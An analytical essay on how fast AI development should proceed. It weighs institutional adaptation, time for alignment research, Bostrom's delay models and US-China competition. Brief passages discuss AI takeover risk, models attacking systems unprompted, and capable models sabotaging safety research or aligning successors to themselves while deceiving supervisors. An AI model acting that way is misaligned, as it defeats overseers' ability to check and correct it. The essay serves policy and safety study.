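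Software companies are an early test of how fast institutions can adapt. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest includes finding out what customers need and taking responsibility for what the company releases. If AI made the coding instantaneous, a project that used to take twelve months would still take eight. In September 2026, Narayanan wrote that many companies had AI writing nearly all their code but were releasing software only moderately faster.

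If this pattern holds elsewhere, organisations can't put AI to use much faster than they can change. That is reassuring about jobs, where harm depends on what employers do. But Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe how organisations change to benefit from AI, whereas Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for changes that reduce harm. Even if a bank takes twenty years to reorganise around AI, it may be unable to stop a kind of fraud that AI made possible this year.

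Kapoor and Narayanan recognise this limit to their argument. In their essay on government intervention for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Narayanan makes another exception for fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, which would remove people from the process that now slows AI research. These delays therefore offer the least protection against misuse and loss of control, which could do the most damage.

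Slow adoption also has drawbacks, and some delays may be unnecessary. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that people who correctly identify a bottleneck too often stop there. In their example, researchers take four years to discover a drug and ten to test it. AI that cuts discovery to one year reduces the total from 14 years to 11, and halving the testing time as well would reduce it to six. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want to know what prevents researchers from doing more of the testing by computer simulation, and how regulators could change their procedures.

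They accept that slowing change can give people time to shape a technology's effects, but object to protecting existing arrangements for their own sake. They face a difficult choice in each case, because the bottlenecks they want to redesign also slow the transition. Removing a duplicate form from a drug application would not reduce safety, but shortening a trial from ten years to five might mean missing a side effect that takes seven years to appear.

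### Whether AI can speed up adaptation

If AI helped institutions adapt as much as it accelerated everything else, they would not fall further behind. Computer security offers some precedent. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have been finding software flaws for years on a scale no human could match. The tools were free for anyone to use, but they mainly helped defenders, who had better access to their own systems. The transition was still rough. When self-spreading malware first appeared, teenagers could bring down major websites, and today schools, hospitals and small government agencies often lack the staff to use the best defences.

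How much AI helps depends on which steps it speeds up. Suppose finding a flaw in hospital software takes 30 days, and writing either an attack or a fix takes another 10. Hospitals then need 110 days to test and install the fix. If both sides start together, attackers are ready on day 40 and the last hospital is safe on day 150, so hospitals are exposed for 110 days. If AI cuts the finding and writing to one day in total, attackers are ready on day 1 and the last hospital is safe on day 111, so hospitals are still exposed for 110 days.

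If defenders get the AI model 90 days before attackers do, the exposure falls to 20 days. For this reason, Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments encourage the defensive use of frontier models before equivalent ones are widely available. Hospitals could remove the remaining 20 days by installing fixes faster, which may depend more on staff and equipment than on AI.

MacAskill and Moorhouse see similar obstacles in government. AI could give officials better forecasts and policy advice, but procurement rules may prevent them from using it, and they may not trust it. Politicians already choose many of their advisers for loyalty rather than expertise. Removing these obstacles takes time, so MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting before officials urgently need the advice.

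There is also a limit to how much of the work people can hand over to AI. Bernardi and colleagues describe a possible future in which AI makes so many decisions, and produces such complicated records of them, that only other AI models can check its work. Institutions might then keep up formally, auditing every decision on time, without anyone in them understanding what they were approving. Narayanan regards the human bottleneck as essential for staying in control. If he is right, institutions are slow partly because people need time to understand decisions and object to them, and AI can't remove that time without also taking people out of the process.

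## Whether extra time makes AI safer

Safety researchers, like legislatures and hospitals, may be unable to keep up with AI. If companies can build a new kind of AI in one year and researchers need five to learn how to control it, slower progress would let the researchers catch up. But AI models can do some of this research, so delaying better models could delay safety work too.

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord gave an early version of the argument in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (2014). They use "takeoff" to mean the period between AI that roughly matches people and AI that far exceeds them at almost everything. A fast takeoff might last days, weeks or months, and a slow one years or decades.

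Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe early safety work as short-sighted because researchers don't yet know what form advanced AI will take, so much of their work may not apply. In a slow takeoff, they would have some years to work on the kind of AI that poses the danger, which could make their work several times more valuable. Many more people would probably work on safety, too. Once the danger seemed imminent, society might put as much effort into AI safety as into climate change, perhaps hundreds of times all the safety work done before. These multiples are guesses, and the second depends on the public responding as Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect.

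They concluded that people who can influence the speed of takeoff should generally try to make it slow. But they thought researchers choosing a technical problem should prepare for a fast takeoff, because few others will have time to help if it happens, so each additional researcher would make a bigger difference.

### The case in 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement with 1,386 signatures, employees of the leading AI companies warned that automating AI research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that society may need the option to buy time. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

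The signers include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. Their signatures are good evidence that people close to the technology are worried about its speed, but not of how much safer extra time would make AI. One signer, Ilya Sutskever, commented that pacing would work only if countries did it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wrote that the idea had made little sense to him in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. In his view, studying them to understand the dangers of advanced AI would have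 been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

By 2026, models could do these things, and some had attacked computer systems without being asked to. Researchers could therefore study real failures instead of imagined ones. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if people spend the time on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend.

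Cotton-Barratt and Ord's point about short-sightedness applies to the timing of a slowdown. Suppose the first models worth studying appear in year three and the first dangerous ones in year five. A one-year pause in year one delays both, so researchers still have two years to study informative models before dangerous ones appear, while the same pause in year four delays only the dangerous models and gives researchers three years.

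An early pause would still help with work that doesn't depend on the latest models, such as training researchers or securing data centres. Amodei's comparison also can't show by itself that 2026 is the right time to slow down. In 2029, someone could likewise call the models of 2026 bacteria and say that the informative ones had only just arrived. Since people could always argue for waiting for a better model, they also need to estimate when waiting becomes too dangerous. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He also thought that recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build more capable successors, was already beginning.

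### How many years researchers need

In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that people can make the risks of AI "very small" with the right choices, and he rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts Gan used, disagreed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wrote for the group that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

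Lifland's colleague Thomas Larsen wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Romeo Dean estimate that one rule for slowing research would gain about a year, which is most likely not enough to prevent AI from taking control. They would use that year to set up a longer-lasting policy, such as an international agreement, and they think much of the year's value comes from the additional time this would make possible.

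The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that American safety rules, relaxed enough to keep the country ahead of China, might reduce the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from the 75% that Gan used to around 40%, though it offers both figures only as examples. The group expects that the United States could gain at most a year or so by acting alone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under its preferred plan, a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

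On these figures, a short slowdown removes almost half the risk, which fits Amodei's claim in September that it could "greatly reduce" the danger. But a 40% chance of takeover is not "very small", the phrase Lifland objected to. The result also depends on the risk at full speed. If that were 10%, the top of the range that Gan reports from surveys of AI researchers, the same proportional cut would leave about 5%. So the two sides may disagree about how dangerous AI is without a slowdown and how much danger is tolerable, as well as about what researchers could achieve in two years.

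There is little evidence on the last question. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects the first few years of delay to be the most valuable, because researchers would do the easiest useful work first. If he is right, researchers could achieve a good deal in two years even if solving the whole problem takes twenty. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

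On the other side, Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. This shows that high confidence isn't possible today, but not how long that will last, since researchers might find a method next year or never.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, takes a position between the two. According to Reed (2026), he thinks the companies' plans for alignment might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they would keep working as AI goes from human-level to superhuman. His doubt raises the problem of short-sightedness again. Today's models are far more informative than those of 2023, but they may still differ from superintelligence in important ways, so methods that work on them may fail later.

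The number of years also depends on whether people can divide up the work. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* raises the possibility that alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose the problem requires 1,000 researcher-years of work that people can do in parallel, followed by ten years of steps that must happen in order. A hundred researchers would finish in 20 years and a thousand in 11, but no number of researchers could finish in less than ten.

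AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person could cut the last ten years of work to one if the steps consist of thinking. It would help much less if each step meant training a new model and watching how it behaved for several months. Nobody has shown which kind of step alignment requires. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accepted that doing research in sequence has some benefit, but expected the amount of extra work in a slow takeoff to matter more.

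Some people want a long delay so that human intelligence can be enhanced before alignment has to be solved. Carlsmith describes such a proposal from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that even the cleverest people alive are not clever enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most versions to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop the enhancement, create people who have it, and wait for those people to do the research. An extra two years would therefore be of almost no use for this plan.

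### Time with capable models

Yudkowsky and Soares would rely on enhanced people to do alignment research, while most of the companies' plans rely on AI. Carlsmith calls human alignment researchers scarce and slow, so he considers making AI safe enough to do this research a central goal of any slowdown. He adds that time still matters when AI does most or all of the work, because even fast researchers need some time to finish.

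If AI does the safety research, an extra year with highly capable models is worth more than an extra year with weak ones. Suppose researchers produce five useful safety results a year with today's models and could produce five a month with much better ones. An extra year would add five results now, but sixty once the better models are available.

The AI Futures Project makes the same argument against some ways of slowing down. If a company may spend only a fixed percentage of its computing power on making models more capable, most of the extra time comes at relatively low levels of capability. The group would prefer to gain time late, when moving too fast is more dangerous and AI is more useful for alignment and for government. So the plan Kokotajlo defends calls for a pause once AI outperforms the top human experts.

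Taken further, this reasoning supports reaching capable models soon and moving slowly afterwards. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case for this combination and attributes it to OpenAI. The argument depends on the difference between timing and pace, since transformative AI would arrive early but the transition would take a long time. By contrast, delaying the whole process by five years would add five years before capable models exist, but perhaps no extra time with them.

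Extra time is also more dangerous later. Gan's scenario favours taking it early because the monthly risk of catastrophe rises so steeply, whereas the AI Futures Project's argument favours taking it late. An extra month is worthwhile if the research done in it lowers later risk by more than the month adds. Both amounts grow as the models improve, so each argument can be right about its part of the problem.

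The models that could speed up safety research might also sabotage it. The AI Futures Project warns that a capable enough model, used to develop its successor, could align that successor to itself instead of to people. Researchers would have to check its work. If they could check only 20 results a year, a model that produced 60 would help them no more than one that produced 20, unless they found a reliable way to automate the checking. The most useful period would be one in which models can do good research but can't yet deceive the people who supervise them. Nobody knows whether there will be such a period or how long it would last.

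Competition could also leave very little time late in the transition, when models are very capable. CA23's *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company is racing to build the most capable AI it can control and would then pause to spend its lead over other companies on alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. In the example above, less than a month with very capable models produces fewer than five results, so the company would have done better to take an extra year with today's models. The AI Futures Project also notes that where security is weak, spending longer at lower levels of capability may be better because rivals have less to steal.

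Carlsmith would apply restraint at each new level of AI capability, with developers meeting a safety standard before they move on to the next. Researchers would then gain some time with every generation of models and would not have to guess when that time would be most valuable. He thinks the picture of a single pause in which researchers solve alignment once and for all is misleading.

### Relative speeds

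All these arguments assume that safety research continues while the development of more capable models slows down. If a government halved the computing power available for both, safety researchers would have twice as long to do everything and would work half as fast. The number of safety results gained for each step in capability is

safety results per step = (safety results a year) / (steps in capability a year)

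and halving both rates leaves it unchanged. In the table, companies at full speed are four years away from a dangerous level of capability, and researchers produce five safety results a year. For simplicity, the rate doesn't rise as models improve.

| Policy | Years until the dangerous level | Safety results a year | Total results by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Slow both by half | 8 | 2.5 | 20 |
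| Slow only capabilities by half | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Double only safety research | 4 | 10 | 40 |

If researchers need 40 results before the dangerous level is safe to reach, slowing everything down delays that level by four years without making it safer. The strictest proposals face this problem in practice, because a ban on almost all AI development would also stop most research on actual AI models. Carlsmith therefore wants any system of restraint to give alignment researchers the computing power and models they need.

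Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, that people should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, generalises the table. The principle rests on the idea that people will eventually develop most of the important technologies that are possible, so long as science continues. Preventing a dangerous invention for ever may be hopeless, but developing the protection first may be feasible. A vaccine that exists before an engineered virus can save millions of people who would die if the virus came first.

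Some protective technologies make a dangerous technology safer, as alignment does, while others, such as vaccines and software patches, defend people against its misuse. A safer design can also replace a more dangerous one. Anthony Aguirre, for example, proposes that companies give up on AI that combines generality, autonomy and high capability, and instead build AI tools that lack at least one of the three. He hopes such tools could provide many of the same benefits. Carlsmith expects more of the benefits to be lost than Aguirre does, but agrees that restraint can involve choosing which kinds of AI to develop, as well as when to stop and start.

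An AI company can change the relative speeds of capabilities and safety research most directly by moving computing power from one to the other. In an illustration by Larsen and Dean, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for making models more capable from 64% to 19%, and raises the share used for other research, including safety, from 4% to 11%. Capabilities research goes from having 16 times as much computing power as other research to having less than twice as much. If progress were proportional to computing power, the company would get about nine times as many safety results for each step in capability. The real gain would be smaller, because safety research also needs good researchers and good ideas, and some of it has to happen in sequence.

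The scheme works only if somebody can tell the two kinds of research apart. The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find this very difficult, since most research will probably mix the two. For example, a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably makes them safer but also more useful, which brings in customers and money for the next model. A company might also describe ordinary development as safety work.

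To address this, the group suggests making companies publish nearly everything they do with the computing power reserved for safety. A company that used it to improve its products would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies would be reluctant to use their best code and algorithms in experiments that their rivals could read about, so they might do the research on models unlike the ones that matter. The group would start with a small compulsory share, perhaps 5% of computing power, and raise it if the rules seemed to produce safety progress.

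Sometimes it is hard to say which technologies are protective. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of AI that imitates the structure of the brain. Some safety advocates opposed it because it would be harder to understand and control than AI with a clearer design. But for the same reason, it might also be worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff might be valuable enough to justify preferring the more opaque design, though they were unsure. Their example shows that the choice of technology can determine the speed of the transition, so a policy that seems protective because it favors a clearer design may be harmful because of its effect on speed.

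### Whether relative speed is a matter of direction

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that AI developers need to slow down as well as steer in the right direction. The independence test holds the order of technologies fixed, and by that test much of the benefit he expects from slowing down comes from steering. If capabilities research slows while safety research continues, safety methods arrive before the dangerous models instead of after them, which changes the order. Only one row of the table changes the speed alone. In that row, both kinds of research slow by half, and there are no extra safety results.

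The last two rows both reach 40 results, so they are equally good as far as safety research is concerned. A government would have some reason to prefer doubling safety research, because that would not postpone the benefits of AI. But doubling the funding won't double the results if experienced researchers are scarce or the steps have to happen in order. Slowing capabilities may then be the only way left to change the relative speeds of safety research and capabilities.

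Overall speed also matters in its own right if some safety knowledge comes only with time. For example, a fault might appear only after a model has been in use for two years. Suppose two of the five results a year come from watching models in use, and keep coming at that rate regardless of research budgets. If a government halves the speed of everything else, researchers produce 3.5 results a year instead of 2.5, and have 28 after eight years instead of 20. The uniform slowdown now helps, though less than slowing capabilities alone would.

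This could also be called a change of order, because the results from observation arrive at an earlier stage of AI development. The same is true of every other benefit of a slower pace, including the extra time for displaced workers to retrain before the next wave of layoffs. But a government needs to know whether it can speed up whatever is lagging. It can speed up alignment experiments by paying for more computers, but no amount of funding would give it two years' experience with a model in two months.

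## The costs and dangers of going too slowly

Waiting two years to gain experience with a model means going without any benefits that better models would have brought in that time. Delay could also leave the world exposed to other dangers, cause progress to build up and then arrive suddenly, let a rival take the lead, or protect the largest AI companies from competition. Each of these is a possible reason to set a minimum speed for the transition, though some are objections only to a particular way of slowing down.

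### Deaths that earlier progress could prevent

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that superintelligent AI could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He begins with a choice between launching it now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when

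(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, but this limit depends heavily on what medicine achieves. If superintelligence raised the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

People could also wait while researchers make the launch safer. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today and r the rate at which research reduces it. The death rate is m₀ before a successful launch (one in 40 a year) and m₁ afterwards (one in 1,400). The delay that gives people now alive the longest expected lives is

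t* = (1/r) · ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

and if this is negative, they should launch at once. With a launch risk of 20%, for example, a year's delay means that 2.5% of people die before a launch they had an 80% chance of surviving. The delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by about two percentage points or more. The table gives the best delay for several combinations.

| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
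|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best only when the risk is high and research reduces it fairly slowly. If research reduces the risk quickly, people don't need to wait long, and if research barely reduces it, they usually gain little by waiting.

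The best delay also differs from person to person. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom adds that poor or ill people have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should allow less delay. An effective treatment for ageing that didn't depend on superintelligence would lengthen the best delay, because people could wait decades at little risk to themselves.

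Bostrom's more detailed model divides the wait into two phases, before and after AI capable of superintelligence exists. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the second phase, when researchers can study the actual system and get its help. He suggests a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, people should hurry through the first phase and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. This resembles the earlier argument for reaching capable models soon and moving slowly afterwards.

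If tests can show how dangerous a system is, the delay before launch should depend on the results, shorter if the system keeps passing and longer if it keeps failing.

### Counting future people

Bostrom's results count only people already alive. If future generations count too, even very long delays can be best, as Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste*. The next table assumes a launch risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, and varies only who is counted. The last row uses his earlier estimate that a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk would justify a year's delay.

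| Who counts | Other existential threats | Best delay | Risk accepted at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | Ignored | 8 months | 19% |
| All future people | 1% a year | 8 years | 9% |
| All future people | 0.1% a year | 29 years | 0.9% |
| All future people | None | 160 years | About 1 in 100 million |

The table assumes that a successful launch would end the other threats. It also assumes that research would keep reducing the risk at the same rate for as long as necessary, which is optimistic over 160 years. The moral assumption matters more than any plausible disagreement about medicine. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. People who valued only their own survival should accept more risk, which worried Binder because they might use better safety techniques to launch earlier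 instead of more safely.

Bostrom's simplest model also adds up years of life without regard to who gets them. He says that x can stand for the share of people a launch would kill, as well as for the chance of killing everyone. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then count as an improvement, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would agree to it. Bostrom also considers versions in which extra years matter less to people who already have many, and these favour somewhat longer delays.

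In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the kind of accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. Bostrom's own claim is narrower. He writes in a preface that deciding which timeline is best overall would require considering other important factors, and he suggests in a reply to readers that concern for existing people may be one component of a more plausible moral view. So the paper shows that delay does real harm, but not that this harm outweighs the risk to future generations.

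### What a slowdown would forgo

Delay can prolong poverty as well as illness. An income of $3 a day takes 35 years to double if it grows by 2% a year, but only about seven if it grows by 10%. People on that income would therefore lose a lot from slower growth, provided that they would have shared in the faster growth.

How much people lose from a slowdown depends on what slows down. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company cuts its research on more capable models and raises the share of its computing power used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. Hospitals and schools could then make more use of existing models. The loss would come later, when people lacked the drugs or machines that only better models could have designed.

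Each month of delay loses roughly as much of these benefits as the month before, so the benefits don't establish a speed below which the transition becomes unacceptable. A further month is justified only if it reduces risk enough to outweigh what is lost.

### Getting stuck at a dangerous level

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that a civilisation may be unable to stagnate safely at whatever level of technology it has reached. Had progress ended in the 1920s, people would have had to keep burning fossil fuels, without modern solar panels or batteries, until they had badly damaged the climate or run out of them. Similarly, a future society might stagnate after learning to engineer viruses but before developing the means to stop them.

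MacAskill thinks stagnation could happen without anyone choosing it. New ideas are getting harder to find, so progress has depended on a growing number of researchers, and populations may soon shrink. AI that could do research would be a way to avoid stagnation, so preventing it for a very long time could leave the world at a level of technology where it can't safely stay.

This is the state risk discussed earlier, and it grows with the length of the delay. If other technologies carry a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year, a five-year delay adds about 1% and a 200-year delay adds 33%. Most of the slowdowns under discussion in 2026 would last between a year or two and about a decade, so the danger of stagnation is a weak objection to them, though it is a strong objection to a permanent ban.

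A temporary pause could become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who plans to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. Officials who wanted to wait a few decades might be replaced by younger ones who wanted to do the same. He thinks competition would usually end such a delay, so the danger is greatest if one country or an international body controls all development. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a treaty with no end date, seem to want superintelligence eventually.

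A pause in AI also differs from the general stagnation MacAskill describes, because other technologies would keep advancing. The yearly risk might fall without superintelligence if biologists went on developing vaccines and faster ways to detect outbreaks. But it would rise if dangerous biotechnology advanced faster than the defences, and then even a decade's delay could do far more harm than the five-year example suggests.

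### Progress stored up during a pause

A pause may also make later progress more sudden. Bostrom warns that hardware and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. People would then have had no chance to learn from the weaker models that would have come in between. In an extreme case, the pause would last until dangerous AI could run on ordinary consumer hardware, which nobody could control.

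For example, suppose that more computing power triples the effective computing power available for training every year, and that better training methods triple it again. Suppose also that a government bans companies from training larger models for two years and then lifts the ban completely.

| What continues during the ban | Increase available when it ends |
|---|---|
| Chip production and better methods | 81-fold |
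| Chip production only | 9-fold |
| Neither | None |

If both continue, companies could soon reach about the level they would have reached without the ban, but in one step instead of over two years. Under the earlier assumption that doubling the speed of progress quadruples the yearly risk (b = 2), three years of steady progress would carry three units of risk, while two years without progress followed by a year at triple speed would carry nine. If risk rises only in proportion to speed, the two paths are equally dangerous, apart from any difference in what people learn along the way.

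The rebound would probably be smaller than 81-fold in practice. Companies would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use for larger models, and researchers often need large experiments to find out whether a new method works. But companies could keep buying chips to serve customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, research on more capable models could have more than three times as much computing power the day after the rule ended.

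A government can limit the rebound by ending a pause gradually, for example by letting the size limit on models triple each year. It could also slow chip production, as a reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI and then resume from a worse position, but thinks pacing could avoid this because governments would adjust the speed continuously instead of stopping and starting. A steady slow pace causes no rebound as long as it lasts, so the rebound argument counts only against ending restrictions abruptly and against restrictions that are likely to collapse.

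Grace's 2022 essay mentions the idea that faster progress now might force later progress to be slower. This would happen if developers used up a fixed stock of chips or easy ideas. But if today's models helped developers build the next ones faster, hurrying now would also speed up later progress.

### Falling behind a rival

Even a steady, slow pace can be dangerous for a country if its rivals don't slow down too. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, by Dan Wang, puts the lead of American AI companies over Chinese ones at six to nine months. With an eight-month lead, the United States could stop for eight months, or go at half speed for sixteen, before China caught up. If China's speed stayed the same, either policy would delay dangerous capabilities by eight months at most.

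When AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump refused, saying that China would catch up and that "whoever wins AI, wins". According to TechRadar's feature on *Pacing the Frontier*, Beijing also dismissed the calls, describing them as fearmongering from a Cold War playbook, and the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. Amodei's essay had described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the United States and the world. Guo was objecting to the anti-Chinese framing, so his reply doesn't show how China would respond to an offer of equal restraint.

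In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because its most important advantage is computing power. The US has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Extra computing power speeds up research less than proportionally, so Parrack estimates that the American company does research about 1.9 times as fast as the Chinese one when their models are equally capable.

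On these figures, even if the American company had used up its lead, it could match its rival's research with about 29% of its computing power. It could use the rest for safety, security and customers, or use some of it to pull ahead again. The United States could also run many more copies of its models than China could. Suppose China has one unit of computing power, the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research. The United States then has 8.5 units left for AI workers in the economy or the armed forces, 17 times as many as China.

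Parrack considers three objections:

- China might pool its computing power while American companies remained divided.
- Export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips, might fail while the United States was going slowly.
- The United States might misjudge its lead and let China pull ahead by accident.

America's advantage would shrink if China pooled its computing power. If a leading American company had a quarter of its country's nine units, it would have 2.25 units, against one for a Chinese project that used all of China's computing power. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the American policy institute CSIS, similarly argues that the computing power China can concentrate in one place matters more than its national total. It finds that China probably has enough chips to match today's leading American training runs, though keeping up may require millions of chips by 2030.

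The weakness is greater if export controls fail as well. With four times as much computing power, a pooled Chinese project would have four units against the American company's 2.25. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will largely fail to slow China, partly because of smuggling. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes American policy in December 2026 as poised between strict enforcement and a more transactional approach to China. Parrack's argument is therefore much stronger for slowing down with enforced export controls than for slowing down regardless of conditions.

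If the United States accidentally lost its lead in AI, the loss would matter most during recursive self-improvement, when a small advantage could grow quickly. A country with nine times as many AI workers as its rival might still be at a disadvantage if the rival's were far more capable. The United States would need good information about Chinese projects, including secret ones, to use most of its lead safely.

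But a leader that speeds up may gain less ground than it expects. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that competitors quickly copy and reverse-engineer AI, so racing ahead often speeds them up too. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Parrack adds that a slower pace would give American companies time to protect their models from spies, since a lead is little use if China can quickly steal it. Slowing down has these benefits only while China is behind and depends on American work, because a Chinese company that reached the frontier by itself would no longer have to slow down.

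If researchers need many years to make superintelligence safe, the United States' lead over China is too short, and both countries will have to slow down together. Lifland and the AI Futures Project propose that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

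The American lead that makes Parrack think the United States can safely slow down would also make an agreement with China difficult. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. If both countries slowed at the same rate, America's lead would take longer to close, and its ninefold advantage in computing power would remain. To reach a deal China would accept, the United States might therefore have to give up some of the advantage that makes slowing down seem safe.

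How slowly a country can go without falling behind a rival depends on how fast the rival is going. If China halved its speed, the United States could halve its own without losing ground. Rivalry also matters only to the extent that it matters who leads. A country that mainly fears losing control of AI has little reason to hurry if that means being the first to lose control.

### Protecting the companies in front

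Rules that slow AI might also concentrate power within a country. At the end of November 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for limits on the same day. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, summarised their appeal as "Stop us, please!" Amodei proposed independent audits, government power to block training or release, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new model to help build the next one. OpenAI's leaders wanted companies to prove their safety measures before building more capable systems.

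David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. He objects to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training computation, about a hundredth of what the leading models use. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that compliance would burden small developers more than large ones. If compliance cost $5 million a year, for example, it would take half the revenue of a company earning $10 million and 0.05% for one earning $10 billion.

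Before the 2026 debate, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey warned in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (IMF, 2025) that licensing hurdles can lock in the advantages of established firms. *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*, by the executive Ravi Kumar S in *Time* magazine, also opposes a slowdown.

Sacks objects to where the threshold is set, so a government could answer him by raising it to 10²⁷ operations. But if training methods keep improving at the rate mentioned earlier, in a little over four years a developer could match today's leading models with only 10²⁵ operations and escape the rule. A regulator could use tests of dangerous capabilities instead, though testing every small developer's model would also cost money.

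Some critics on the left share the worry about power but not Sacks's enthusiasm for speed. Scott (2026) argues that government-backed pacing could make a few companies indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but doesn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Their complaint is mainly about who controls the pace, and independent regulators could address much of it.

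Even fair rules that slow AI development could protect the leaders, because challengers would take longer to catch up. A company that would have caught up in three years would need six if everyone went half as fast. But rapid progress can concentrate power more severely. A six-month lead makes a company's models about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if capabilities double every year, and 64 times as capable if they double every month. Whether slowing down helps or harms competition depends on which effect is larger. During rapid recursive self-improvement, the second effect would be larger, so slowing down would help.

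Slowing down could also give governments dangerous powers. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause might require a strong apparatus of control, and that an exemption for national security could move AI into secretive military projects and make a coup easier. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi accepts that steering AI means empowering some group of people and that this is worrying, but he thinks the danger from AI makes steering necessary anyway and that people should work out the best way to do it.

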